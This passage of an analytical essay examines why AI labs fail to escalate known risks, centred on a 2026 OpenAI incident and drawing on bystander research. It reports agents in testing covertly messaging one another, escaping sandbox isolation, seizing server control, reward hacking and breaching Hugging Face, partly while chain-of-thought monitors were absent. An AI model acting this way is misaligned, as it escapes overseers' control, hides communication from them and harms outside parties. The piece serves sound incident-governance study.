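# Why known AI risks go unreported inside the organisations that build AI

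## What does it mean for a known AI risk to go unreported?

A known AI risk goes unreported when someone who builds or tests an AI system has seen enough evidence of a danger to justify an investigation, but no warning reaches anyone able to act on it. The organisations concerned are mainly the companies that train large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which people in the field call laboratories. They also include the firms that test these companies' models or supply them with services.

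The problem is older than AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of disasters that included Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It argues that people knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept the organisations from acting. It therefore rejects the common view that such events are freak accidents.

People still need to report problems even when monitoring is automated. Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, as cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

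### Terms

A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so. Examples include a gap in a network's defences and a model's tendency to lie about tasks it failed. A hazard becomes a known risk once at least one person in or working for the organisation has seen enough evidence to justify an investigation, even if that person misread the evidence.

An incident is an event in which a hazard caused harm or breached a boundary that should have held. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both, as when a model breaks out of a closed test environment but does no damage.

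An internal report means telling someone in the organisation about a hazard through any channel, including informal ones such as chat messages. Escalation means passing that report to someone with more authority to act on it. Disclosure means telling someone outside the organisation, such as an affected company, another laboratory, a regulator or the public.

Other writers draw these lines differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event a "hazard", as its *Name it to tame it* explains. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and note that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Laws also differ, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident"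 by harm that has already happened, while California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if no harm has happened yet.

These differences matter to an employee deciding whether to report. A model that escapes its test environment but does no damage counts as an incident under the definition above, at most as a hazard under the OECD's, and not as a serious incident under the AI Act's. If a company's reporting form covers only harm, an employee who sees such an escape can honestly leave the form blank.

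### Who is involved

Inside a laboratory, research teams train the models and watch the training runs. Security teams guard the computers and networks, and safety teams look for dangerous behaviour in the models. Product managers plan what to release and when. Executives settle conflicts between these groups, and a board supervises the executives. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each risk have a risk owner who is responsible for managing it, and that an independent audit team be able to challenge management's decisions.

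Many hazards first appear during a safety evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit security holes. Laboratories run these tests before release to decide what protections the model needs. They often run them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure the model's full abilities.

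Outside firms run some evaluations because a developer's own staff may overlook a risk or feel pressure to play it down. Some of these firms also have specialist knowledge or test environments that the developer lacks.

Reports can also go to rival laboratories, whose models may share the same faults. Laboratories sometimes share findings. In 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and exchanged results with OpenAI before publishing. Regulators receive some reports by law. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) adds the customers who deploy AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and the platforms whose systems those agents interact with. Evidence of a single hazard can therefore be split among several companies, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single actor can see all of it.

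### Six steps a warning must pass

Suppose a tester leaves a model running overnight in a sandbox that should have no internet access. One line in the log shows that the model fetched a page from a public website. A warning about this has to get through six steps before it can protect anyone, and it can be lost at any of them.

1. Someone notices a signal. The log runs to forty thousand lines, and the tester looks only at the final score. Nobody ever opens the file.
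2. That person reads the signal as a hazard. The tester sees the line but takes it for a logging error, or assumes that the site is on a list of permitted addresses.
3. They accept that it is theirs to raise. The tester recognises a hole in the sandbox, but another team runs the sandbox and has surely seen it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility: each person becomes less ready to act when others could act instead.
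4. They tell someone. The tester means to write to a manager. The release is on Thursday, though, and the last colleague who held up a release had an unpleasant month.
5. The person they tell acts or escalates. The manager thanks the tester and files a low-priority ticket. Stopping the tests would take a director's approval, and the manager does not ask for it.
6. Outsiders who need to know hear of it. The laboratory closes the hole. The owner of the website never learns that an AI system visited, and neither does a rival laboratory that uses the same sandbox software.

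Warnings do not always follow this order. An employee may go straight to a regulator, or the website's owner may spot the visit before anyone at the laboratory does. The sequence still helps locate a failure, which matters because different steps need different remedies. Better log-reading tools, for example, would have helped at the first step but not at the fifth.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel that a harm must pass through to enter a public database of AI incidents. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. According to the paper, biases at successive stages compound multiplicatively.

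The same arithmetic applies to warnings inside a company. If each of the six steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 53 percent of warnings would get through (0.9⁶). At eight times in ten, only 26 percent would. These success rates are invented, and real steps are probably not independent, since a laboratory whose testers are afraid to raise problems may well have managers who are afraid to pass them on. Even so, the calculation shows how an organisation could lose most of its warnings without a glaring weakness at any one step.

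### Unnoticed, accepted and concealed risks

A risk is known only once someone has noticed it. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that selected patients for extra care, using past spending as a stand-in for how ill they were. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it. A better reporting channel would not have helped them, because nobody had noticed the problem.

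Leaders can also hear a warning and decide to live with the risk. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that brought it down. Kroll and colleagues treat this as a bank accepting more risk than it could bear.

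Accepting a risk isn't always reckless, and few products ship without known faults. But a company has accepted a risk only if someone with the authority to take it knew about it and chose to take it. If an engineer without that authority decides alone that a hole in the sandbox can wait until next quarter, the risk has gone unreported and the company has not accepted it.

Concealment means that someone who knows of a hazard deliberately acts to keep others from finding out, for instance by deleting a log or misdescribing a test to a regulator.

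These cases can look identical from outside the organisation. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner was already proven in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in key ways, pilots did not hear of the differences, and fatal crashes followed. The pilots' ignorance alone does not show whether an engineer never passed the point on, a manager judged it minor, or someone decided to keep quiet. To find out, an investigator needs to know who knew what, when they knew it, and what they decided.

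Those facts are in internal messages and minutes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when incident records stay inside the developer, outsiders cannot analyse them or hold the developer to account. A written limit on acceptable risk would help, because an outsider could then check whether the company had knowingly stayed within it. Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set such a limit in the form the researchers recommend. Developers set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and most third parties cannot tell what it is.

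The people who give accounts of these events also have something at stake. It is embarrassing for a company to say that nobody told its leaders about a risk, but usually less damaging than admitting that they knew. A former employee with a grievance may see a cover-up where there was only confusion. The best-known recent case rests partly on the company's own account. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that an internal team had seen agents gain disallowed internet access in late May, weeks before agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. It also reported that in early July the significance of the agents' messages to one another was "not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response.

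### Why nobody knows how common it is

Outsiders can study a lost warning only after something reveals it, such as an accident, a leak, a lawsuit or a company's own admission. They cannot count the warnings that stay hidden, so the share of known hazards that go unreported at AI laboratories is unknown, and no current data source comes close to providing it.

Public databases do not fill the gap, because a hazard known only to a few people in one organisation has almost no way into them. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue built from public submissions, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. Both depend mostly on news articles, and the same researchers judge that such databases capture only a fraction of AI harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of recorded incidents with companies' financial filings, adds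 that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

Posts by users are another source, with a similar weakness. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered posts from the social network X that reported AI systems behaving deceptively. It warns that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing what they see, and that nobody can work out the true rate of such behaviour without the laboratories' internal monitoring data.

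Lemieux and Abouzeid assembled a set of 18 AI-agent incidents from 2026, which could include only incidents that had been both observed and disclosed. They refer to the missing incidents as the "dark figure", criminology's term for offences that never reach the statistics, and give reasons to think the number is large. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two of the reported cases, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents.

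Only one source in the collection gave the total needed to calculate a rate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. That figure measures how often agents misbehaved under particular test conditions, not how often staff keep quiet about misbehaviour they have seen.

The set also contains no comparable situations in which nothing went wrong, which weakens claims about causes as well as frequency. If an investigation finds that nobody was responsible for managing the hazard, that may explain the failure. But laboratories where warnings regularly get through may have the same problem, and nobody has had reason to investigate them.

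Some industries can estimate how much goes unreported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by the researcher Richard Dolbeer that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, which receive reports from at least ten sources besides the main one. Overlapping sources make it possible, in principle, to estimate how many events all of them missed. Suppose one list contains 80 events, a second, compiled independently, contains 50, and 40 events appear on both. The first list contains 40 of the second list's 50 events, or 80 percent, so its 80 events suggest a true total of about 100. Outsiders have no such pair of lists for the hazards that AI laboratory staff notice, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI that could be used to start compiling one.

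## Why did warnings that OpenAI staff saw in May 2026 not prevent the July breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they exchanged messages on a shared internal server, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for a way to pass the tests. More than six weeks before the break-in, some OpenAI staff had seen agents exchange messages this way and get online.

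Most of what outsiders know about this comes from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on August 26, 2026. Together they give the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first message on the server | Nothing on record |
| Around May 26 | Got onto the internet through the server | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
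| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the server and warned its maker |
| July 7–8 | Got online again and set up a new message board | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing on record |
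| July 16–17 | | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public notice and wrote to it as a customer |
| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | Disclosed OpenAI's role publicly |

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of who knew what. Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training were outside their remit. Almost all the agent records they read dated from July 7 or later, after the three warnings. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

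The company had reason to choose its words carefully. Outside lawyers worked on the response, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A statement about what leaders knew could matter a good deal in a lawsuit, but that is not evidence that the statement is false.

### Late May: one team sees the message board

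The message board began on May 12, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed for its task and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents started finding notes like this and adding their own. By May 26, agents had also found a way onto the internet through the same server. That was less than three weeks after OpenAI began testing the research model behind most of the later break-in, going by the dates in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

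OpenAI describes its staff's part in this in only one sentence. It writes that, around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI does not name the team or say how the team interpreted what it saw, or whether anyone filed a report, told a manager or tried to stop the runs.

Of the six steps a warning must pass, only the first, noticing the signal, clearly succeeded. The warning then stopped somewhere between the second step (reading the signal as a hazard) and the fifth (acting on it or passing it to someone more senior), but the published record does not show exactly where. The team may have thought the behaviour was harmless, or it may have told a manager who did nothing.

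Some press accounts claim more than OpenAI has admitted. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI has admitted only that a team saw internet access that the rules forbade, and has not said whether that team knew how the agents had got out. The claim that "the company knew" also fails to distinguish that team from the people who could have stopped the tests, who did not know, according to OpenAI.

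The sighting still meets the definition of a known risk, and also of an incident, because the agents had crossed a boundary they were not meant to cross. It was also the warning that came early enough to affect how the model turned out. OpenAI trained the research model during May and June, while the message board and the route to the internet were both open. The company later reviewed one of the training runs that fed into the model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply during training. It also found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems they were not supposed to access, which made them more likely to do it again. Because staff left the leak open in May, this behaviour could have become habitual by July, though OpenAI says only that such rewards may have contributed.

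### June 27: responders decide that the test can go on

The second warning reached staff whose job was to handle such alerts. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, in which agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

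By this point, staff had seen a signal, investigated it and correctly identified its source. The failure came at the fifth step, when someone had to act or escalate.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One plausible explanation is that responders mistook the agents' break-ins for normal test behaviour, because ExploitGym asks models to break into systems. If so, they overlooked where the break-ins were happening. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it relied on the sandbox to keep them isolated. An agent moving around the network outside its own sandbox was evidence that the containment had failed.

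The word "advised" also leaves it unclear who made the decision. If the on-call staff had the authority to let the run continue, OpenAI accepted the risk, even if on poor information. If the decision belonged to someone more senior who never heard about it, a known risk had gone unreported. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who makes decisions in such incidents, including who can pause or end a run. That suggests this was not fully clear in June, although OpenAI may only be writing down rules that staff already followed.

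On the evening of June 26, agents took administrator control of the server and created their own user accounts. They kept that control until July 4. OpenAI does not say whether anyone checked the server for this on June 27, or whether the responders had heard what the other team saw in May.

### July 5: leaders see a break-in but not the message board

The third warning was much harder to overlook because heavy use by agents brought the server down late on July 4. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas, and software that let an intruder run commands. They concluded that someone had gained administrator-level control.

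Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5, and a rebuilt server was online less than six hours later. They withdrew the agents' login details, blocked the route that had given them control, and limited the requests that agents could make. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

Those repairs suggest that responders had worked out that agents were at least part of the problem. According to OpenAI, they had not realised that the agents were working together. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed or recognise the significance of the agents' communication.

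Eight days earlier, in June, responders had looked at the same server and identified the message board by name, or something close to it. It is harder to explain why this finding didn't alert the security leaders than why the research team's finding in May didn't. The research team and the security leaders may seldom have spoken, whereas the June responders were handling security alerts, which those leaders were responsible for. Either the June finding never reached the leaders, or it reached them in a form that nobody connected with the July takeover. OpenAI does not say which. The responders probably also had the evidence, because they had preserved the storage of the server on which agents had been leaving their messages.

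OpenAI has changed its public account of whether it knew about the agents' message board when it cleared it. After company staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference in early August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July and removed the agents' ability to post them. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, then wrote on X that the company had not been aware of the agents' covert communications at that point. In the later post, OpenAI describes the clearing of the board as a "side effect" of rebuilding the server.

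The rebuilt server kept agents off the internet for less than two days. They got back on just after midnight UTC on July 8, and that afternoon they set up a second message board by a different method. This time nobody noticed. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which scan the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, might have caught it. The company already ran them on many of its large training runs, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the version of the monitors it uses now would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

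### July 16 to 20: two companies investigate the same event

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had got into its systems, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected.

That message shows how little the earlier warnings had spread. By July 17, different people at OpenAI had seen agents get online without permission, move through a network and take over a server. Anyone who knew all of this might have wondered whether an unidentified intruder at a company that hosts AI datasets was an AI agent. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone did, so this failure belongs to the second step, recognising what a signal means.

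The answer came from a different alert on July 19, when a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity involving the server's credentials after agents had attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says it had no indication then of a link to Hugging Face. On July 20 its responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its systems, and that the name of OpenAI's server had turned up in its investigation.

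So each company had part of the answer. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the server's name, or whether the two companies could have worked out the answer when they were in touch on July 17. A routine request to cancel some passwords brought the facts together.

The sixth step, telling outsiders who need to know, therefore came late for Hugging Face. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, put the delay at roughly ten days from the intrusion. For most of that time OpenAI did not know what had happened, and it told Hugging Face on the day it found out. JFrog had heard about the flaw in its software within about a day of responders finding the takeover. Security teams have long had a routine for telling vendors about software flaws, but OpenAI has not described a comparable routine, in place by early July, for telling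 anyone that its agents had escaped.

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but OpenAI did not mention what staff had seen in May, June or early July, either in the statement or in the updates it added a week later. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had also broken into real systems during testing.

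### Why did the team that saw the board not alert security leaders?

OpenAI has not answered this question. When a reporter asked in August, a spokesperson repeated the line about hindsight and said that work on coordination was continuing. The technical report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Some of the possible explanations have more support so far than others.

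The team may not have seen a danger. Agents often cheat in training by finding unintended ways to earn a reward, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI says that all current frontier language models do this and that the company has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. A team used to this might have seen an agent asking around for a missing file as one more bug to fix. OpenAI's statement that nobody yet understood the wider implications of the board and the internet access fits this explanation, which is also the most flattering one for the company.

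Or the team may have recognised a problem but not known where to report it. An agent that enters a forbidden network to finish its task concerns both the people who train models and the people who secure computers. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and it has promised to make clearer who is responsible. This evidence is indirect because it comes from a list of remedies, not from an account of what happened in May.

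Another possibility is that the team told someone who did not pass the warning on. In its post, OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated" early signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. That could describe such a warning, but it could also refer only to the June 27 decision, so it is weak evidence of what happened a month before.

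Finally, people may have kept quiet because they feared the consequences of delaying a research project. Neither of OpenAI's August documents offers evidence of this, but a company's own report on an incident is unlikely to include it. The independent researchers spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth, but asked about the agents' behaviour, not about what the staff had told their managers.

### What could staff have known at the time?

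OpenAI's main defence is that the signals look clear only in hindsight. This has some merit, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The software developer Simon Willison was also sympathetic, writing on August 8 that he could see how a company might miss a tiny share of its agents leaving each other messages in filenames (Willison, 2026). He wrote this before OpenAI disclosed the May sighting. His argument would excuse a company that noticed nothing, but OpenAI staff had noticed the message board twice.

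A better argument for the company is that its staff had to pick this signal out from many others. A team that sees dozens of odd behaviours a week can't call the head of security about every one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar sightings that spring came to nothing, so it is hard to say how much this one stood out.

There are hints that the message board staff saw in May did not stand out much. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that several researchers told them the models had tended to create and use various improvised message boards since at least May. In September, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported another case from earlier in the year, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had written about it. If staff knew about such boards at the time, that could explain why one more did not alarm them. It would also mean that more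 people had the chance to report concerns. However, the researchers cited in the footnote may have learned of the earlier boards only during the July investigation.

The defence has to be judged separately for each date. On May 26 the rules said that certain agents must not reach the internet, and the team had seen agents reach it. Anyone who then looked at the server could have found two weeks of notes, many of them in plain text. It was reasonable to expect somebody to tell the people who ran the sandbox, and to expect those people to find the hole. Neither step required predicting an attack on Hugging Face, which nobody could have done at that point and which it would be unfair to blame the team for missing. Expecting OpenAI to halt its research programme on the same evidence would have been a much larger demand.

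By June 27 the defence is weaker. Responders had a security alert, and they knew which evaluation had caused it and that agents were communicating and moving through the network. This was enough to show that the sandbox was failing to contain the agents, even if no one could foresee what would happen in July. Stopping the run would presumably have wasted some computing time and delayed a test score. Looking more closely at the server would have been even less disruptive, and might well have revealed the unauthorised accounts that responders found when they examined it on July 5.

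On July 5, the leaders lacked an important fact that colleagues had already established, so the failure was one of communication inside the company rather than foresight. The decision to restart on July 7 looks poor even given what the leaders did know. Nobody could have been expected to know about the security hole that agents used the next day, but the hole that agents had used in June had also been unknown until they found it. A model that has just discovered one unknown flaw may discover another, yet OpenAI put agents back to work on the same kind of task within two days, without the monitors that read their reasoning.

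In its summary of the report, Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Different people were responsible for these two failings. The June responders saw the warning sign but did not stop the test, whereas the July leaders acted on the signs they saw but missed the rest.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a post published the same day, it goes further, writing that they "should" have done so and listing weaknesses in responding to and escalating early warnings among the things that contributed to the incident. The company has not said which signals it means, or who should have responded to them.

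### Would an earlier warning have prevented the breach?

If the May team had gone straight to the security leaders, the outcome would have depended on what OpenAI did with the warning. On July 5, a warning did reach people with authority, and the response was quick and competent, but responders treated the takeover as a fault in a server. They repaired the server, and the agents found another way through it soon after testing resumed. If the leaders had ordered the same kind of repair in response to the May warning, the result might have been no better.

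OpenAI took much stronger measures once it knew about Hugging Face. It blocked ExploitGym from running, cut the research environment's connections to the internet, and within days shut down the family of research models involved. The first two steps required no new technology, so OpenAI could have taken them on June 27 or July 5, but no leader believed on those dates that the situation called for them.

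Knowing about the message board might have persuaded a leader that repairing one hole at a time was unlikely to keep up. If agents work alone, closing a hole deals with the agent that found it, and the next agent has to start from nothing. If they share what they learn, a single discovery soon becomes available to all of them. At least two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the agents sharing information by the end of June, but according to the company, the leaders who approved the repairs in July had not heard about it.

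## Why does each team assume that another team owns the hazard?

Several teams at a laboratory can often see the same hazard, or different parts of it, and each may leave it to another. The warning is then lost at the third of the six steps, where someone has to accept that it is theirs to raise. This can happen because people hold back when they know that others could act, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s. It can also happen because the company has divided up its work in a way that leaves the hazard outside everyone's job, so everyone can do their own job properly without addressing it. Political theorists and accident investigators have had more to say about this second cause.

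### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing, though later researchers have questioned this account. Commentators at the time blamed the indifference of city life. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suggested that each witness had held back because there were other witnesses.

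They gave three reasons why this might happen. Witnesses share the responsibility for helping, so each feels less pressure to act. They also share the blame if nobody helps. And a witness who can't see what the others are doing can assume one of them has already called for help.

To test the idea, the researchers put each student volunteer alone in a small room to talk with other students over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were all recordings. One was of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the volunteer could not ask the others what they were doing, and the experimenter had said that he would not be listening. The researchers timed how long each volunteer took to leave the room and report the seizure to an assistant in the corridor, and ended the wait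 after six minutes if the volunteer had not done so.

| Other listeners, as the volunteer believed | Volunteers | Reported before the man's voice cut out | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 percent of those who believed that four others were listening.

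The volunteers who stayed in their rooms were worried about the man. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether he was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these volunteers were still deciding whether to help. Volunteers in the larger groups also said that the presence of other people hadn't affected what they did, although the timings show that it had. If an investigator asks staff why they didn't report a warning, their answers could therefore be honest but leave out the main cause.

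When each person becomes less likely to report, the chance that somebody reports doesn't necessarily fall. If five people each have a 31 percent chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is about 84 percent (1 − 0.69⁵). For two people at 62 percent each, it is about 86 percent, and for the lone listeners it was 85 percent. By the time his voice cut out, the man would have been about as likely to get help from five listeners as from one, but he would have waited longer for it. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, he had about an even chance of help from a single listener and none from a group of five.

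This is less reassuring for a company than it looks, because the calculation assumes that people decide independently. Colleagues who have all heard the same manager call a problem minor may all stay silent. The experiment was also small, and two of its three groups had only 13 people each.

### Clear emergencies and ambiguous signals

Later research has confirmed the effect and found limits to it. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from experiments on more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, which the researchers attribute to people recognising a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew one another.

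The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports an earlier experiment by Fischer and others in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, 44 percent of those alone and 40 percent of those with company went to help.

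In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied street-camera footage of 219 real public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9 percent of them, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present. In *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?*, Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues (2022) examined footage of 80 conflicts and found that bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene when there was danger.

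The street footage is compatible with diffusion of responsibility outside the laboratory, because Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped, not how ready each person was to help. Their videos showed an average of about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened. With so many people present, the victim usually got help even though most did nothing. Some later writers also overstate the limits of the bystander effect. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites the 2011 review as showing that the effect "does not hold" in violent or dangerous emergencies. The review's general finding was that danger weakens the effect, though in certain cases the presence of others did not reduce helping.

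An ambiguous sign of trouble in an AI system is more like the skinny man than the brute, because a strange line in a log doesn't look like an emergency and nobody is visibly hurt. Speaking up risks things like embarrassment and a delayed release, and Fischer and colleagues found the bystander effect weaker when the risks of helping were physical. Like the student at the intercom, an engineer also can't easily see whether another team has already reported the problem. The OpenAI staff who saw agents using a message board in May 2026 were probably in this position.

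The comparison is imperfect because colleagues know one another, which should make the effect weaker than it is among strangers on a street. The effect can persist even when an emergency seems clear, since most of the volunteers in the 1968 experiment took the seizure to be real and serious. Even so, 26 of 65 later ticked a box to say that they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 that they had thought it must be some sort of fake. Since some of them doubted a man who said he was dying, people can surely doubt what they read in a log file.

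### The volunteer's dilemma

People might also calculate that it is better to leave a hazard to others, even if they clearly understand the danger. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple game, the volunteer's dilemma, that shows how. A group of N people all know about a problem. If at least one of them reports it, everyone gains a benefit U. Anyone who reports it loses K, which is smaller than U. If nobody reports it, nobody gains anything.

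A person who is alone will report, because U is worth more than K. In a group, each person would rather somebody else did it. Suppose that everyone stays silent with the same probability, q. Reporting costs a person K for certain. It makes a difference only if all the others stay silent, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so it is worth U × q^(N−1) on average. If that were more than K, everyone would report, and if it were less, nobody would. Behaviour settles where the two are equal, which gives

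q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).

All N people stay silent with probability q^N, which equals (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). The results below assume that a person loses a fifth as much by reporting as each person gains from the report (K/U = 0.2).

| People who know | Each stays silent | Nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody reports rises towards 20 percent, the ratio of cost to benefit. So in this game, telling more people about a hazard makes it less likely that anyone will report it. Every player understands the danger and would report it if they were the only one who knew.

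Several of the game's assumptions fail in a real company. The players choose at the same moment and can't talk, while an engineer can ask a colleague whether anyone has filed a report, which might be enough to end the dilemma. The players also all lose the same amount by acting, but a permanent member of the security team risks much less by reporting a hole in the sandbox than a contractor whose work is up for renewal. Finally, the players all know that there is a problem and how many others know about it, while each employee may have seen only part of the problem.

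Other assumptions make the game too optimistic. One is that a single report is certain to succeed. If staff instead expect managers to act on only half of the warnings they get, and expect a second report to fare no better than the first, the benefit of reporting halves, K/U becomes 0.4, and the chance that none of five people reports rises from 13 percent to 32 percent. Staff have more reason to speak up if they think a second report would add weight to the first. The game also counts only each person's own gain from reporting. When a hazard mostly threatens outsiders, an employee who cares only about their own position may gain so little from a report that K is larger than U. In that case, they will keep quiet even if they know that nobody else has seen the hazard.

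The evidence on bystanders supports the game's prediction that individuals become less ready to act as groups grow, but not its prediction that help becomes less likely overall. By the calculation from the seizure experiment, the man had about the same chance of help at every group size, and in the street footage a larger crowd made help more likely. People may be less calculating than the game's players, or care more about victims. The formula is best read as showing that silence can arise among sensible people who all want the problem fixed, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

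The equal-probability solution is also only one way the game can settle. In another, a particular person always reports and everyone else correctly relies on them. Nothing in the game determines who that person is, which is one argument for companies to name a risk owner in advance.

### The problem of many hands

Everyone in the seizure experiment and in Diekmann's game knows enough to act, but in a large organisation there may be nobody who does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in a 1980 article on government officials. So many officials contribute to a decision, and in such different ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each person by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known. He rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible for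 everything. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, which tends to mean that no individual answers for anything.

Thompson was mainly concerned with assigning responsibility after the event, but the same division of work can also stop a warning beforehand. Suppose that one team at a laboratory builds a sandbox and relies on the testers to notice any escape. The testers look at scores and leave the network to a third team, which watches for outside intruders and treats traffic from the sandbox as approved testing. If an agent gets out, each team can give a sensible reason why the escape was not its concern. Nobody has held back as Darley and Latané's volunteers did. No team could see the gap without knowing what the other two were assuming.

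### General Motors and the ignition switch

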